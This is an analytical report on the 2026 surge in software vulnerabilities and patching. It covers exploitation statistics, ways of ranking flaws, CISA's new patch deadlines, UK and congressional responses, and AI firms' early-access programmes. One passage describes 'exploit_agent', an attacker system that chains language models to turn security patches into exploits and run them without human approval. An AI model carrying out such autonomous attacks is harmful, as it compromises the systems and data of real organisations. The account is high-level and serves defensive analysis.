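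PHP was also one of several emergencies that week. EconoTimes lists newly disclosed flaws in Node.js and the media program Plex, along with breaches linked to two services that software developers use. At about this time, Vijay Rayapati, who runs the software start-up Atomicwork, told his roughly 30 engineers to drop everything and put security first, according to Holmes in *‘Nobody’s Ready’*, an article in The Information. He was responding to a run of security incidents over the previous 48 hours. For a firm that size, the order probably stopped most product development. This is only one start-up, so it doesn't show how common the reaction was, though curl's maintainers had also put other work aside for security reports.

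#### What harm followed

Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws before most defenders knew about them. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fix, but could not tell whether it would have worked against a real system. CrowdSec saw 1,187 internet addresses try to exploit the flaws by the end of Sunday 25 October. About 130 new addresses appeared each day from Friday onwards, with no sign that the rate was rising. CrowdSec sells a filter that blocks such attempts and could gain from exaggerating the danger, but it reported no mass exploitation and noted that no public exploit worked reliably on an ordinary PHP set-up.

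The first apparently successful attack came to light around 26 October, the day CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that sensors belonging to the AI company Perplexity recorded an attacker running code through them. The sensors were "honeypots", decoy machines set up to attract attackers, so the attack harmed no real organisation, but it proved that the method worked. Some real victims may not have noticed a break-in or may have kept quiet about it.

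Judging by the public record, the shutdowns did more damage than the attackers. The justice minister, David van Weel, acknowledged on the first evening that they had an "impact in our digital society" (Dagblad010's *Van Weel* (2026)). Two days later the NCSC concluded that the flaws were complicated to exploit and that large-scale abuse was less likely than it had first thought, according to Nieuws.nl's *NCSC* (2026). In hindsight, many of the sites could probably have stayed up until the patch arrived. Shutting them down was still sensible on Wednesday morning. Whittaker admits expecting a wave of mass hacks, and losing a login service for a day is much better than letting a stranger control it. The closures may also have prevented some attacks, which would make the danger look smaller afterwards than it was.

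The episode is also a rough test of the claim that hurried patching breaks things. Operators around the world installed the fix as fast as they could, often within hours. Neither Whittaker nor EconoTimes, both writing nine days later, mentions any service broken by the patch. Small websites can fail without making the news, and the biggest hosts had received the fix early enough to test it first. But if emergency patches routinely brought down large systems, some of the damage should have shown up in those nine days.

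## How many of the flaws attackers use

Rushing a patch is worth the risk only if attackers are likely to use the flaw before the organisation would normally have installed the fix. Attackers tried to use the PHP flaws before a fix was out, but they don't use most flaws. In The Straits Times, Josh Bressers counted 1,363 known exploited vulnerabilities against 100,000 disclosed in 2026. That is about 1.4%, but the two numbers probably cover different flaws.

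### What the 1.4% measures

VulnCheck, where Bressers works, normally counts every flaw with a first confirmed attack in a given period, however old the flaw is, and divides the total by the number of CVEs published in that period. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 such flaws in the first half of 2026, which also comes to 1.4%. Many of the flaws counted this way are old. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025. According to CyberScoop, 422 of them had 2025 CVE numbers, which is about 1% of that year's new flaws.

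Garrity found only about 200 flaws in the first half of the year that attackers started exploiting within 31 days of publication, so Bressers much more likely counted flaws of any age than only those published in 2026. If so, the number of exploited flaws was up 54% from the 884 with six weeks of the year left, and on course to end about 75% above 2025. If Bressers counted only flaws published in 2026, the number had more than tripled from the 422.

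If the total number of flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays the same, defenders have twice as many dangerous flaws to deal with. For example, 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The share held steady between June and November, but it was down from about 1.8% in 2025, so the number of exploited flaws has grown more slowly than the catalogue.

Even that fall is partly an effect of paperwork. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of published and exploited flaws, refuses to divide one count by the other, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers and this raises only the published total. The growth in exploited flaws is a better guide to the danger, and three organisations have measured it:

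| Who counted | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, flaws of any age | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November | 54%, with six weeks left |
| Google | 127 | 141 in eight months | 67% per month |
| Cisco Talos, from CISA's list | First nine months | First nine months | 37% |

The last row comes from *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), a review by the security research group at the network company Cisco. Published CVEs grew by 105% over the same nine months. Rosendahl adds that CISA's list had already grown by 30% the year before, so 37% is only a slight acceleration.

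VulnCheck's count of 1,363 is harder to reconcile with earlier counts. Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists including VulnCheck's, had 674 new entries after eight months, or 84 a month. Reaching 1,363 by mid-November from there would have taken about 270 a month. Attacks may have surged in the autumn, but VulnCheck may also have added old cases in bulk or changed what it counts. Its analysts have produced very different growth rates before. Condon (2026), in *Quantifying 2026 Routinely Targeted Vulnerabilities (So Far)*, reported a 59% rise from the same period of 2025, while Garrity's figures imply a rise of about 14% for the first half of the year. Without a monthly breakdown, VulnCheck's total is weak evidence of an autumn surge.

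### Why the counts are too low and too late

Google's 141 exploited flaws come to 0.23% of disclosures, according to Markovic. That is a sixth of VulnCheck's share, probably because Google and VulnCheck accept different kinds of evidence. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said VulnCheck will list a flaw if a reputable researcher reports on social media that attackers have used it. VulnCheck also covers plug-ins for the website software WordPress, which CISA mostly leaves out.

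Every such list is a lower bound, because many victims never notice a break-in or work out which flaw the attacker used. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoy machines, which run real vulnerable software, recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws. CISA had added only 12 of them to its list.

CISA's list can omit flaws that attackers are using, as happened in November with OpenEMR. This is free software for medical records, and its makers estimate that 100,000 medical providers use it. On 8 November VulnCheck published CVEs for a batch of OpenEMR flaws, and within a day attackers were using five of them against the decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. By 4 December CISA had not listed any OpenEMR flaws, so a clinic that relied on its list would have had no warning.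 All the attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so a few people may be responsible for them.

Flaws also take time to reach the lists. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added the median exploited flaw to its list 80 days after the flaw was published. As of mid-November, about 40% of the flaws published in 2026 had been public for less than 80 days, according to Epoch AI's monthly totals. Some of these will later be listed as exploited, so the 2026 figures will rise even if attackers do nothing new.

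### How soon attacks begin

Published figures for the time between disclosure and attack range from minus seven days to 80 days. The lowest comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, whose average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the 2025 average at minus seven days, meaning that attackers started, on average, a week before a patch came out.

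That average is possible even if most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers use one flaw 60 days before its patch and five others four days after theirs. The average is about minus seven days, although five of the six attacks came after a patch. Patching faster would help with those five but not the first, which is a "zero-day", a flaw that attackers use before the vendor knows of it.

The security company Rapid7 reported that attacks in the third quarter of 2026 started an average of three days after disclosure, and 71% started within a week (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). But Rapid7 tracked only 43 newly exploited flaws, all with high severity ratings. VulnCheck's longer list includes many flaws that attackers first exploited months or years after publication, which explains most of the gap between Rapid7's three days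 and VulnCheck's 80.

VulnCheck's median was 120 days in 2025, so attackers seem to be getting faster. But the quickest attacks have not become more common. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The share that attackers used on or before publication day fell from 29% to 23%. The drop in the median therefore seems to come from flaws that were a few months old.

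Google's September study found a clearer increase. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone, according to Mascellino. All exploited flaws together rose from 10.5 a month to 18. By subtraction, flaws that attackers used only after disclosure rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, accounting for 60% of the total increase. Greig quotes the researchers as concluding that "rapid, targeted weaponization", rather than a flood of new zero-days, drove the increase.

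Attackers still use many old flaws. A third of the flaws in Rosendahl's review of CISA's list date from 2025 or earlier. Among the flaws that attackers targeted most in 2025, 32% were more than ten years old, according to Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*. Organisations that still have those flaws need to install patches that have been available for years, rather than install new ones within hours.

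### What attackers have done with AI

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had built with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the exploit first. In September Google said only that it was "possible" that attackers were using AI to study patches, and it had seen no fully automatic attacks on real targets.

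Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system its analysts call exploit_agent, which they found on a server the operators had left exposed. The system connects several language models and continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that when the system identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it without human approval. The same server held data from victims, many of them apparently French media, entertainment and education websites. Google infers from comments in the code that the operators speak Russian.

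This is direct evidence that attackers can automate the step from patch to exploit. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Riley and Otto, 2026) does not report how often the system succeeded, how long it took, or how many patches it tried without success. Google also says such systems are easier to detect for now because they leave many traces.

The case of PaperCut, a maker of print management software, provides better evidence on timing. Attackers were already using two flaws in its software in late August. After the company disclosed them, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, probably using AI-written exploits. At one organisation, they took control of the whole Windows network within minutes.

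Much of what AI produces is useless to an attacker. Hundreds of supposed exploits for the PHP flaws appeared within days of the October patch, but most were broken and probably written by AI. Peterson (2026) explains in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that most of the entries VulnCheck's staff reject from the code-sharing site GitHub are rejected because they contain no exploit code at all. Counting files labelled "exploit" will therefore greatly overestimate the threat.

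Flaws that AI found don't seem unusually attractive to attackers either. Garrity matched 1,061 of them against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%. Many of the flaws were also only months old, so attackers may have had little time to use them. One of the 14 was a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, found by an AI agent from the company Hacktron. Six groups of attackers were using it within a week of disclosure.

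### Choosing what to fix first

Organisations have four main ways to rank their flaws:

- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the 0-to-10 severity scale. It measures how much damage an attack could do, and a high score does not mean that an attack is likely.
- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model run by FIRST. It estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, as 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* explains.
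- Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities replace prediction with confirmed attacks, but they are incomplete and late.
- Exposure depends on the organisation. A flaw in a public login page is more urgent than the same flaw on a machine that outsiders can't reach. Of Rapid7's 43 exploited flaws, 34 required neither a password nor any action by a user, so exposure alone was often enough.

Severity and likelihood of exploitation give very different rankings. Cisco Talos (2026) looked at about 3,700 flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more in mid-2026. EPSS gave 95% of them less than a 5% chance of exploitation. Only 32 had a chance of 50% or higher, and 25 of those were already on CISA's list.

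Suppose an organisation has 1,000 open flaws and time to fix 100 this month. The numbers below are invented, except that 95% of the most severe flaws have a low predicted chance of exploitation, as in the Talos data.

| CVSS score | EPSS chance for each flaw | Number of flaws | Flaws attackers will probably use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 or more | 1% | 95 | 0.95 |
| Below 9 | 20% | 15 | 3 |
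| Below 9 | 3% | 80 | 2.4 |
| Below 9 | 0.2% | 805 | 1.6 |
| All | | 1,000 | about 10.5 |

If the organisation ranks by CVSS, it fixes the 100 flaws that score 9 or more. That removes about 3.5 of the 10.5 flaws that attackers will probably use, or a third. If it ranks by EPSS, it fixes the 5 severe flaws with a 50% chance of being used, the 15 with a 20% chance and the 80 with a 3% chance. The same amount of work removes 7.9, or three-quarters.

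The EPSS ranking leaves 95 very severe flaws open, and attackers will probably use one of them somewhere. EPSS predicts attacks anywhere in the world, so to judge its own risk, it helps the organisation to consider which of its machines are exposed. If 50 of the 80 flaws with a 3% chance of attack are on machines that outsiders can't reach, the organisation would do better to use those 50 fixes on severe flaws in its public systems.

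Ranking works less well for bundled updates. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws by Talos's count, and attackers were known to be using one of them (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Customers have to install such updates whole, so they mostly choose which machines to update first and how long to test.

### Patch now or test first

People who favour testing first point to the small share of flaws that attackers use. Dontje (2026) writes in *There's only so much code* that "disclosure does not equal weaponization" and notes that attackers had used three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 complains that company boards mistake the explosion in discovery for an explosion in attacks, "which hasn't materialized". AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked,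 and people still chose the targets. Rapid7, Cisco and VulnCheck all sell help with deciding which flaws matter, so they benefit if customers believe that most flaws are unimportant.

The same side has less evidence that rushing patches causes harm. Nobody has published a failure rate for emergency patches, and the rushed PHP fix caused no reported outage.

Those who favour patching at once think the share of flaws attackers used in the past will be a misleading guide. Attackers ignored most flaws partly because a good exploit took an expert days or weeks, but a system like exploit_agent can attempt one for every patch. Ivan Milenkovic's view that waiting is now the greater risk depends on this argument, as does Silvanovich's advice to treat the time from patch to exploit as zero. Anthropic's tests partly support the argument, since Mythos Preview built exploits for 16 of 39 recently patched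 flaws.

If they are right, EPSS could fail when organisations most need it, because it learns from past attacks. In the example above, suppose AI raises every flaw's chance of being used to at least 3%. Attackers would then use about 35 of the 1,000 flaws, and the best possible choice of 100 fixes would remove only 8 of those 35. Better ranking would not be enough, so the organisation would have to install far more patches.

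A shortage of exploits was probably not the main reason attackers left so many flaws alone. In 2025 VulnCheck tracked exploits for more than 10,000 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and attackers used 422 of those flaws. Many of the exploits were fake, but attackers still seem to have passed over a lot of flaws they could have used. They also have easier methods. Phishing, which means tricking people into giving up access, was still the most common way attackers got in during the third quarter of 2026, according to *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026).

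If AI had already removed the old limit, the number of exploited flaws should be growing at least as fast as the catalogue. Through September it grew much more slowly on CISA's list and somewhat more slowly in Google's data. VulnCheck's November total may be the first sign of a change. The case for patching immediately therefore rests mostly on a forecast, though a well-founded one, since Google found its first fully automatic attack system only in the autumn.

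The evidence for patching quickly is strongest for software that is exposed to the internet and has public code, because attackers can easily compare versions and reach their targets directly. PHP, OpenEMR and the web applications that exploit_agent watched all fit that description. The evidence is weaker for internal systems. The NSA's classified network is presumably cut off from the public internet, so an outside attacker with a new exploit would first need another way in. The agency may have had secret reasons to hurry, but the public data on attacks would have supported taking a few more days to test.

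## What governments, vendors and AI companies have done

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which updates patching rules from 2019 and 2021 (CISA, 2026). The directive usually gives agencies longer to fix a flaw on an internal system than on one that outsiders can reach. The 2021 rules had set a single deadline, normally two weeks, for every new flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

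The directive is one of the few 2026 measures that could reduce the work of installing patches. Much of the other public and private effort went into finding flaws, which AI had already made easy.

### CISA's new deadlines

For each flaw, an agency has to answer four yes-or-no questions. Can outsiders reach the affected machine? Is the flaw on CISA's list? Could an attacker automate every step of the attack? Would the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control? The 16 possible combinations of answers lead to five deadlines, which the security company Tenable describes in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026):

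| Deadline | Typical flaw |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | On CISA's list and gives total control |
| 3 days | Not on the list, but gives total control of an exposed machine through an attack that can run automatically |
| 14 days | Most other listed flaws and some dangerous unlisted ones |
| 60 days | Allows an automatic attack, but gives only partial control of an internal machine |
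| Next major upgrade or rebuild | None of the four risk factors applies |

Tenable reads the strictest deadline as covering internal machines too. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), mentions that deadline only for flaws with all four risk factors, though it may have chosen them as the clearest example.

The group in the last row of the table saves the most work. When CISA tried the method on one large civilian agency, only 1% of cases fell into the three-day groups and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. A deferred flaw becomes more urgent as soon as CISA lists it as exploited, but the list misses many attacks and records others late. Some machines will therefore stay unpatched while attackers are using the flaw.

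The method also adds to the work of triage. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes answers for every CVE to all the questions except the one about exposure. But Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* puts the coverage at 45.8%, which would leave agencies to judge the rest themselves. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, gains from pointing out the gap because it sells ratings that it says cover 90%. CISA's rating programme is only about two years old, and much of the gap may be in older flaws.

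FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't. This assumption is safer, but it makes more flaws urgent. FedRAMP (2026) also brought forward the date for adopting its new rules from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. It will revoke the certification of any service that isn't following them after 7 March 2027. Providers can sometimes block access to a flaw instead of patching it immediately, which gives them more time to test.

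Three days leave an agency very little time for testing. If it must also look for intruders, CISA's guidance recommends collecting evidence and then installing critical patches within 24 hours of the flaw's listing, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that CISA had rejected a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Wiley Rein calls even the chosen deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Tenable cites a Verizon report that gives this view some support. In 2025 organisations took a median of 43 days to resolve vulnerabilities fully, and they completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from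 38% the year before.

Cybersecurity Dive notes that vendors can take more than three days to write a patch, in which case an agency would have to disconnect the vulnerable device. The agency could be without a critical system until the patch arrived and its staff had checked it. Dutch operators accepted a similar loss in October, but they knew a fix was coming the same day.

The directive's deadlines take effect on 7 December, so it has no results yet and can't have forced anyone to rush patches before the November outages. It exempts national security systems and certain military and intelligence agency systems, which presumably include the NSA's classified network. Private companies such as JPMorgan Chase don't have to follow it, although CISA encourages them to. The FAA, as a civilian agency, will have to comply.

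### The executive order and Gold Eagle

Eight days before CISA issued its directive, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and security. It directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with private companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA, 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws (PolicyRisk, *White House Moves to Fast-Track and Shield U.S. AI Development*). The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and companies take part voluntarily (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

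The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning so that people don't unknowingly search the same code. It is also meant to find and validate flaws itself, decide which fixes are most urgent, and coordinate the distribution of patches. Some work has already been duplicated. Two companies independently found one of the PHP flaws, and Anthropic sent maintainers many repeat reports of its own. A clearinghouse that removed duplicates and checked reports before forwarding them would save maintainers a lot of time, but it would help a bank less, because the bank would still have to test each patch on its own systems.

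The White House unveiled the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle, about two weeks after the 30-day deadline. The technology newsletter Runtime wrote that it looked much like the coordination system the administration had discarded the year before, and carried a summary describing it as "CISA with some extra bits". There is little public evidence so far of what it has achieved. In November, four months after the launch, two senators complained that the country still had no coordinated strategy for AI-assisted defence.

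The order's funding and hiring provisions also do little for the people who write and install patches. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the White House budget office has to assess whether existing grant programmes could support developers of AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities. Such grants would make finding flaws even cheaper. The order also required the government's personnel office to widen its hiring of cybersecurity specialists by 1 August. This is more promising because new staff could install patches, but it helps federal agencies, not open-source maintainers.

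### Britain's advice on the "patch wave"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice in May that carried no deadlines or penalties. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare to install more patches, faster and more often. He advised them to start with systems exposed to the internet and work inwards. He also recommended automatic patching for all devices, and hotpatching, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

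Automatic patching removes most of the labour and delay of installing updates, but it can also mean that nobody tests them first. This is a reasonable trade-off for office laptops if the updates arrive in stages, because a bad one will then stop only a few people from working. It is riskier for a payment server, where a single fault can affect every customer. Hotpatching avoids a restart, but the patches still need testing, as the patch that could crash Windows Server 2025 showed.

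Whitehouse also wanted vendors to use memory safety more, which means writing software in ways that rule out memory errors. He recommended containment too, which limits what an attacker can reach after breaking into one part of a system. Both would reduce the number of urgent patches, but rewriting old code takes years, and memory safety doesn't prevent errors such as a missing permission check. The centre warned that some old technology may no longer be viable if nobody can secure it, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. This may be the most expensive part of the advice for British banks, which still depend heavily on old systems.

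The advice is voluntary, so it is hard to tell whether it has had any effect. Five months later, Oxford City Council still had to close its website because of the PHP flaws, but no patch existed yet, so more preparation would not have let the council install one.

### Proposals in Congress

In September, before the outages, Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act with sponsors from both parties. The bill would create a $100 million pilot programme at CISA to give operators of critical infrastructure free access to the leading AI models, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026).

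For many of these operators, finding flaws is the wrong step to pay for. A small water utility mostly runs bought software, so it usually can't repair the code, and it may have nobody free to install the vendor's patches. A model could still help it list its software and decide what to patch first.

A bill reported on 18 November, in the week of the NSA and Apple outages, would create a review board for cybersecurity and AI. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. The board could find out whether patches caused the outages at JPMorgan and the NSA if Congress gave it the power to demand change logs, but it wouldn't directly make any step of fixing vulnerabilities easier. Neither bill has produced results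 yet.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, made the most complete proposal in a letter of 17 November. They wrote that testing and installing patches on interconnected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026). They wanted AI tools that could develop and test fixes as well as find flaws, and wanted CISA to speed up the tools' adoption by banks, hospitals and utilities.

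The senators also proposed a national competition to shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting systems from it. That time is a better measure of success than the number of flaws found or patches written, because it includes installing the patches. The AI Cyber Challenge of 2025 tested only finding flaws and writing patches.

Cantwell and Rounds addressed their letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the White House task force on AI. Clayton described the problem in a Fox Business interview that same day. The Associated Press summarised him as blaming "security upgrades", and his own words make clear that he meant security patches. He said that institutions were patching "because these vulnerabilities have been identified", that some upgraded systems were "not coming back as expected", and that in other cases systems were failing to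 hand work over to each other properly. This is a plausible account of how patches break things, but he doesn't connect it with any particular outage in the remarks that Greig and Smalley quote.

### Early access to the models

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.4, and that vendors could use both companies' tools to fix their products before the public had access to the tools.

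This arrangement favours large firms. JPMorgan was a launch partner and Microsoft was scanning its own code with Mythos by April, while most community banks had to wait. Smaller organisations still benefit when a big vendor fixes widely used software, since one Microsoft patch protects every clinic that runs the affected program. But fixing a program that a bank has written for itself protects only that bank and its customers.

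The executive order partly addresses the complaint. PolicyRisk reports that the order calls for wider access to security tools for state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, these tools would include "covered frontier models", the order's term for models whose hacking ability passes a set threshold.

Being left out may have mattered less than it seemed, because even the best-equipped participants couldn't fix everything they found. Anthropic made a model of the same class generally available nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, and Microsoft expected its SharePoint backlog to last well beyond that.

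Glasswing has produced many results, but most are discoveries of flaws rather than fixes. By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The credits pay for searching and can also pay for drafting patches, but maintainers are mainly short of time to check the models' output.

### Changing the release schedule

Runtime doubts that Patch Tuesday, which dates from 2003, still suits releases as large as July's. Dell customers had trouble with that release straight away, and Microsoft had to stop updating the affected computers while it investigated.

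Software makers could instead release smaller updates more often, as curl now does. If Microsoft moved from monthly to weekly releases, a finished fix would wait three or four days on average instead of about 15. Each update would contain about a quarter as many changes, so engineers could trace a fault more easily.

Weekly releases would give customers more work, though. Suppose a bank needs 40 hours of testing and restarts for each release, however small the release is. It would spend 480 hours a year on monthly releases and 2,080 on weekly ones. The bank could install only every fourth release, but attackers would then have up to three weeks longer to study the patches it had skipped. Weekly releases would therefore suit organisations with automated testing much better than those that test by hand.

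A vendor could also split its releases by urgency. Attackers were known to be using only one of the roughly 1,400 flaws fixed in Microsoft's October release. Microsoft could have sent out the fix for that flaw alone, which customers could have tested quickly, and kept the others for later. But this would work only if nobody else found the remaining flaws in the meantime.

### Whether to slow down

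Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. They argue that a report doesn't make anyone safer if nobody has time to read it. People who want the reports to continue reply that attackers will find the same flaws anyway, so it is better for maintainers to hear about them first.

The PHP flaws partly support that reply, because somebody tried to exploit them before the patch came out. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, expects a "vulnerability tsunami" within months that will leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure, according to a post from The Express that Hendrix and Faler cite. His warning is a reason to start early, but it also means he expects people to find flaws faster than they can fix them.

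Much depends on how long it takes to check a report. Suppose a finder has 200 flaws in one program, 20 of them severe, and can't tell which. The maintainers have 500 hours, need ten hours for each fix, and fix the severe flaws first. The finder can send them a random 50 reports or all 200:

| Hours to check each report | Severe flaws fixed if the finder sends 50 | Severe flaws fixed if the finder sends all 200 |
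|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Sending everything is much better when checking is quick, because the maintainers can pick out the worst flaws. If checking a report takes as long as writing a fix, the extra 150 reports achieve nothing, since the maintainers never get to them. curl is close to the last row because its team spends most of its time deciding whether a report is right. A large vendor with its own security staff may be closer to the first row.

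Slower reporting would do less harm if finders were better at sorting flaws by severity. If the finder in the example could identify the 20 severe flaws, it could report those first and lose nothing by holding back the rest. Anthropic prioritizes the findings its models rate most serious, but maintainers disagree with many of those ratings.

How long a finder should keep a flaw secret depends partly on how likely attackers are to discover it themselves. If they have a 5% chance of discovering it in any month, the risk over three months is about 14%. If the monthly chance is 20%, the three-month risk is about 49%. The more easily AI rediscovers flaws, the stronger the case for Anthropic's new 30-day limit. But if a vendor misses the deadline, publication tells every attacker about a flaw that has no patch, so shorter limits reduce the danger only if vendors work faster. Anthropic's limit has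 not yet taken effect, so nobody knows how many vendors can meet it.

Even if Anthropic slowed down, it couldn't slow anyone else. Other companies' models are close behind, and Gold Eagle relies on voluntary cooperation.

Keeping a vulnerability secret can still protect many users if the people preparing a fix use the time well. PHP's developers did so by letting the largest web hosts patch first. This probably made millions of websites safe before most attackers knew where to find the flaw, but it disadvantaged the smaller operators who had to close their sites.
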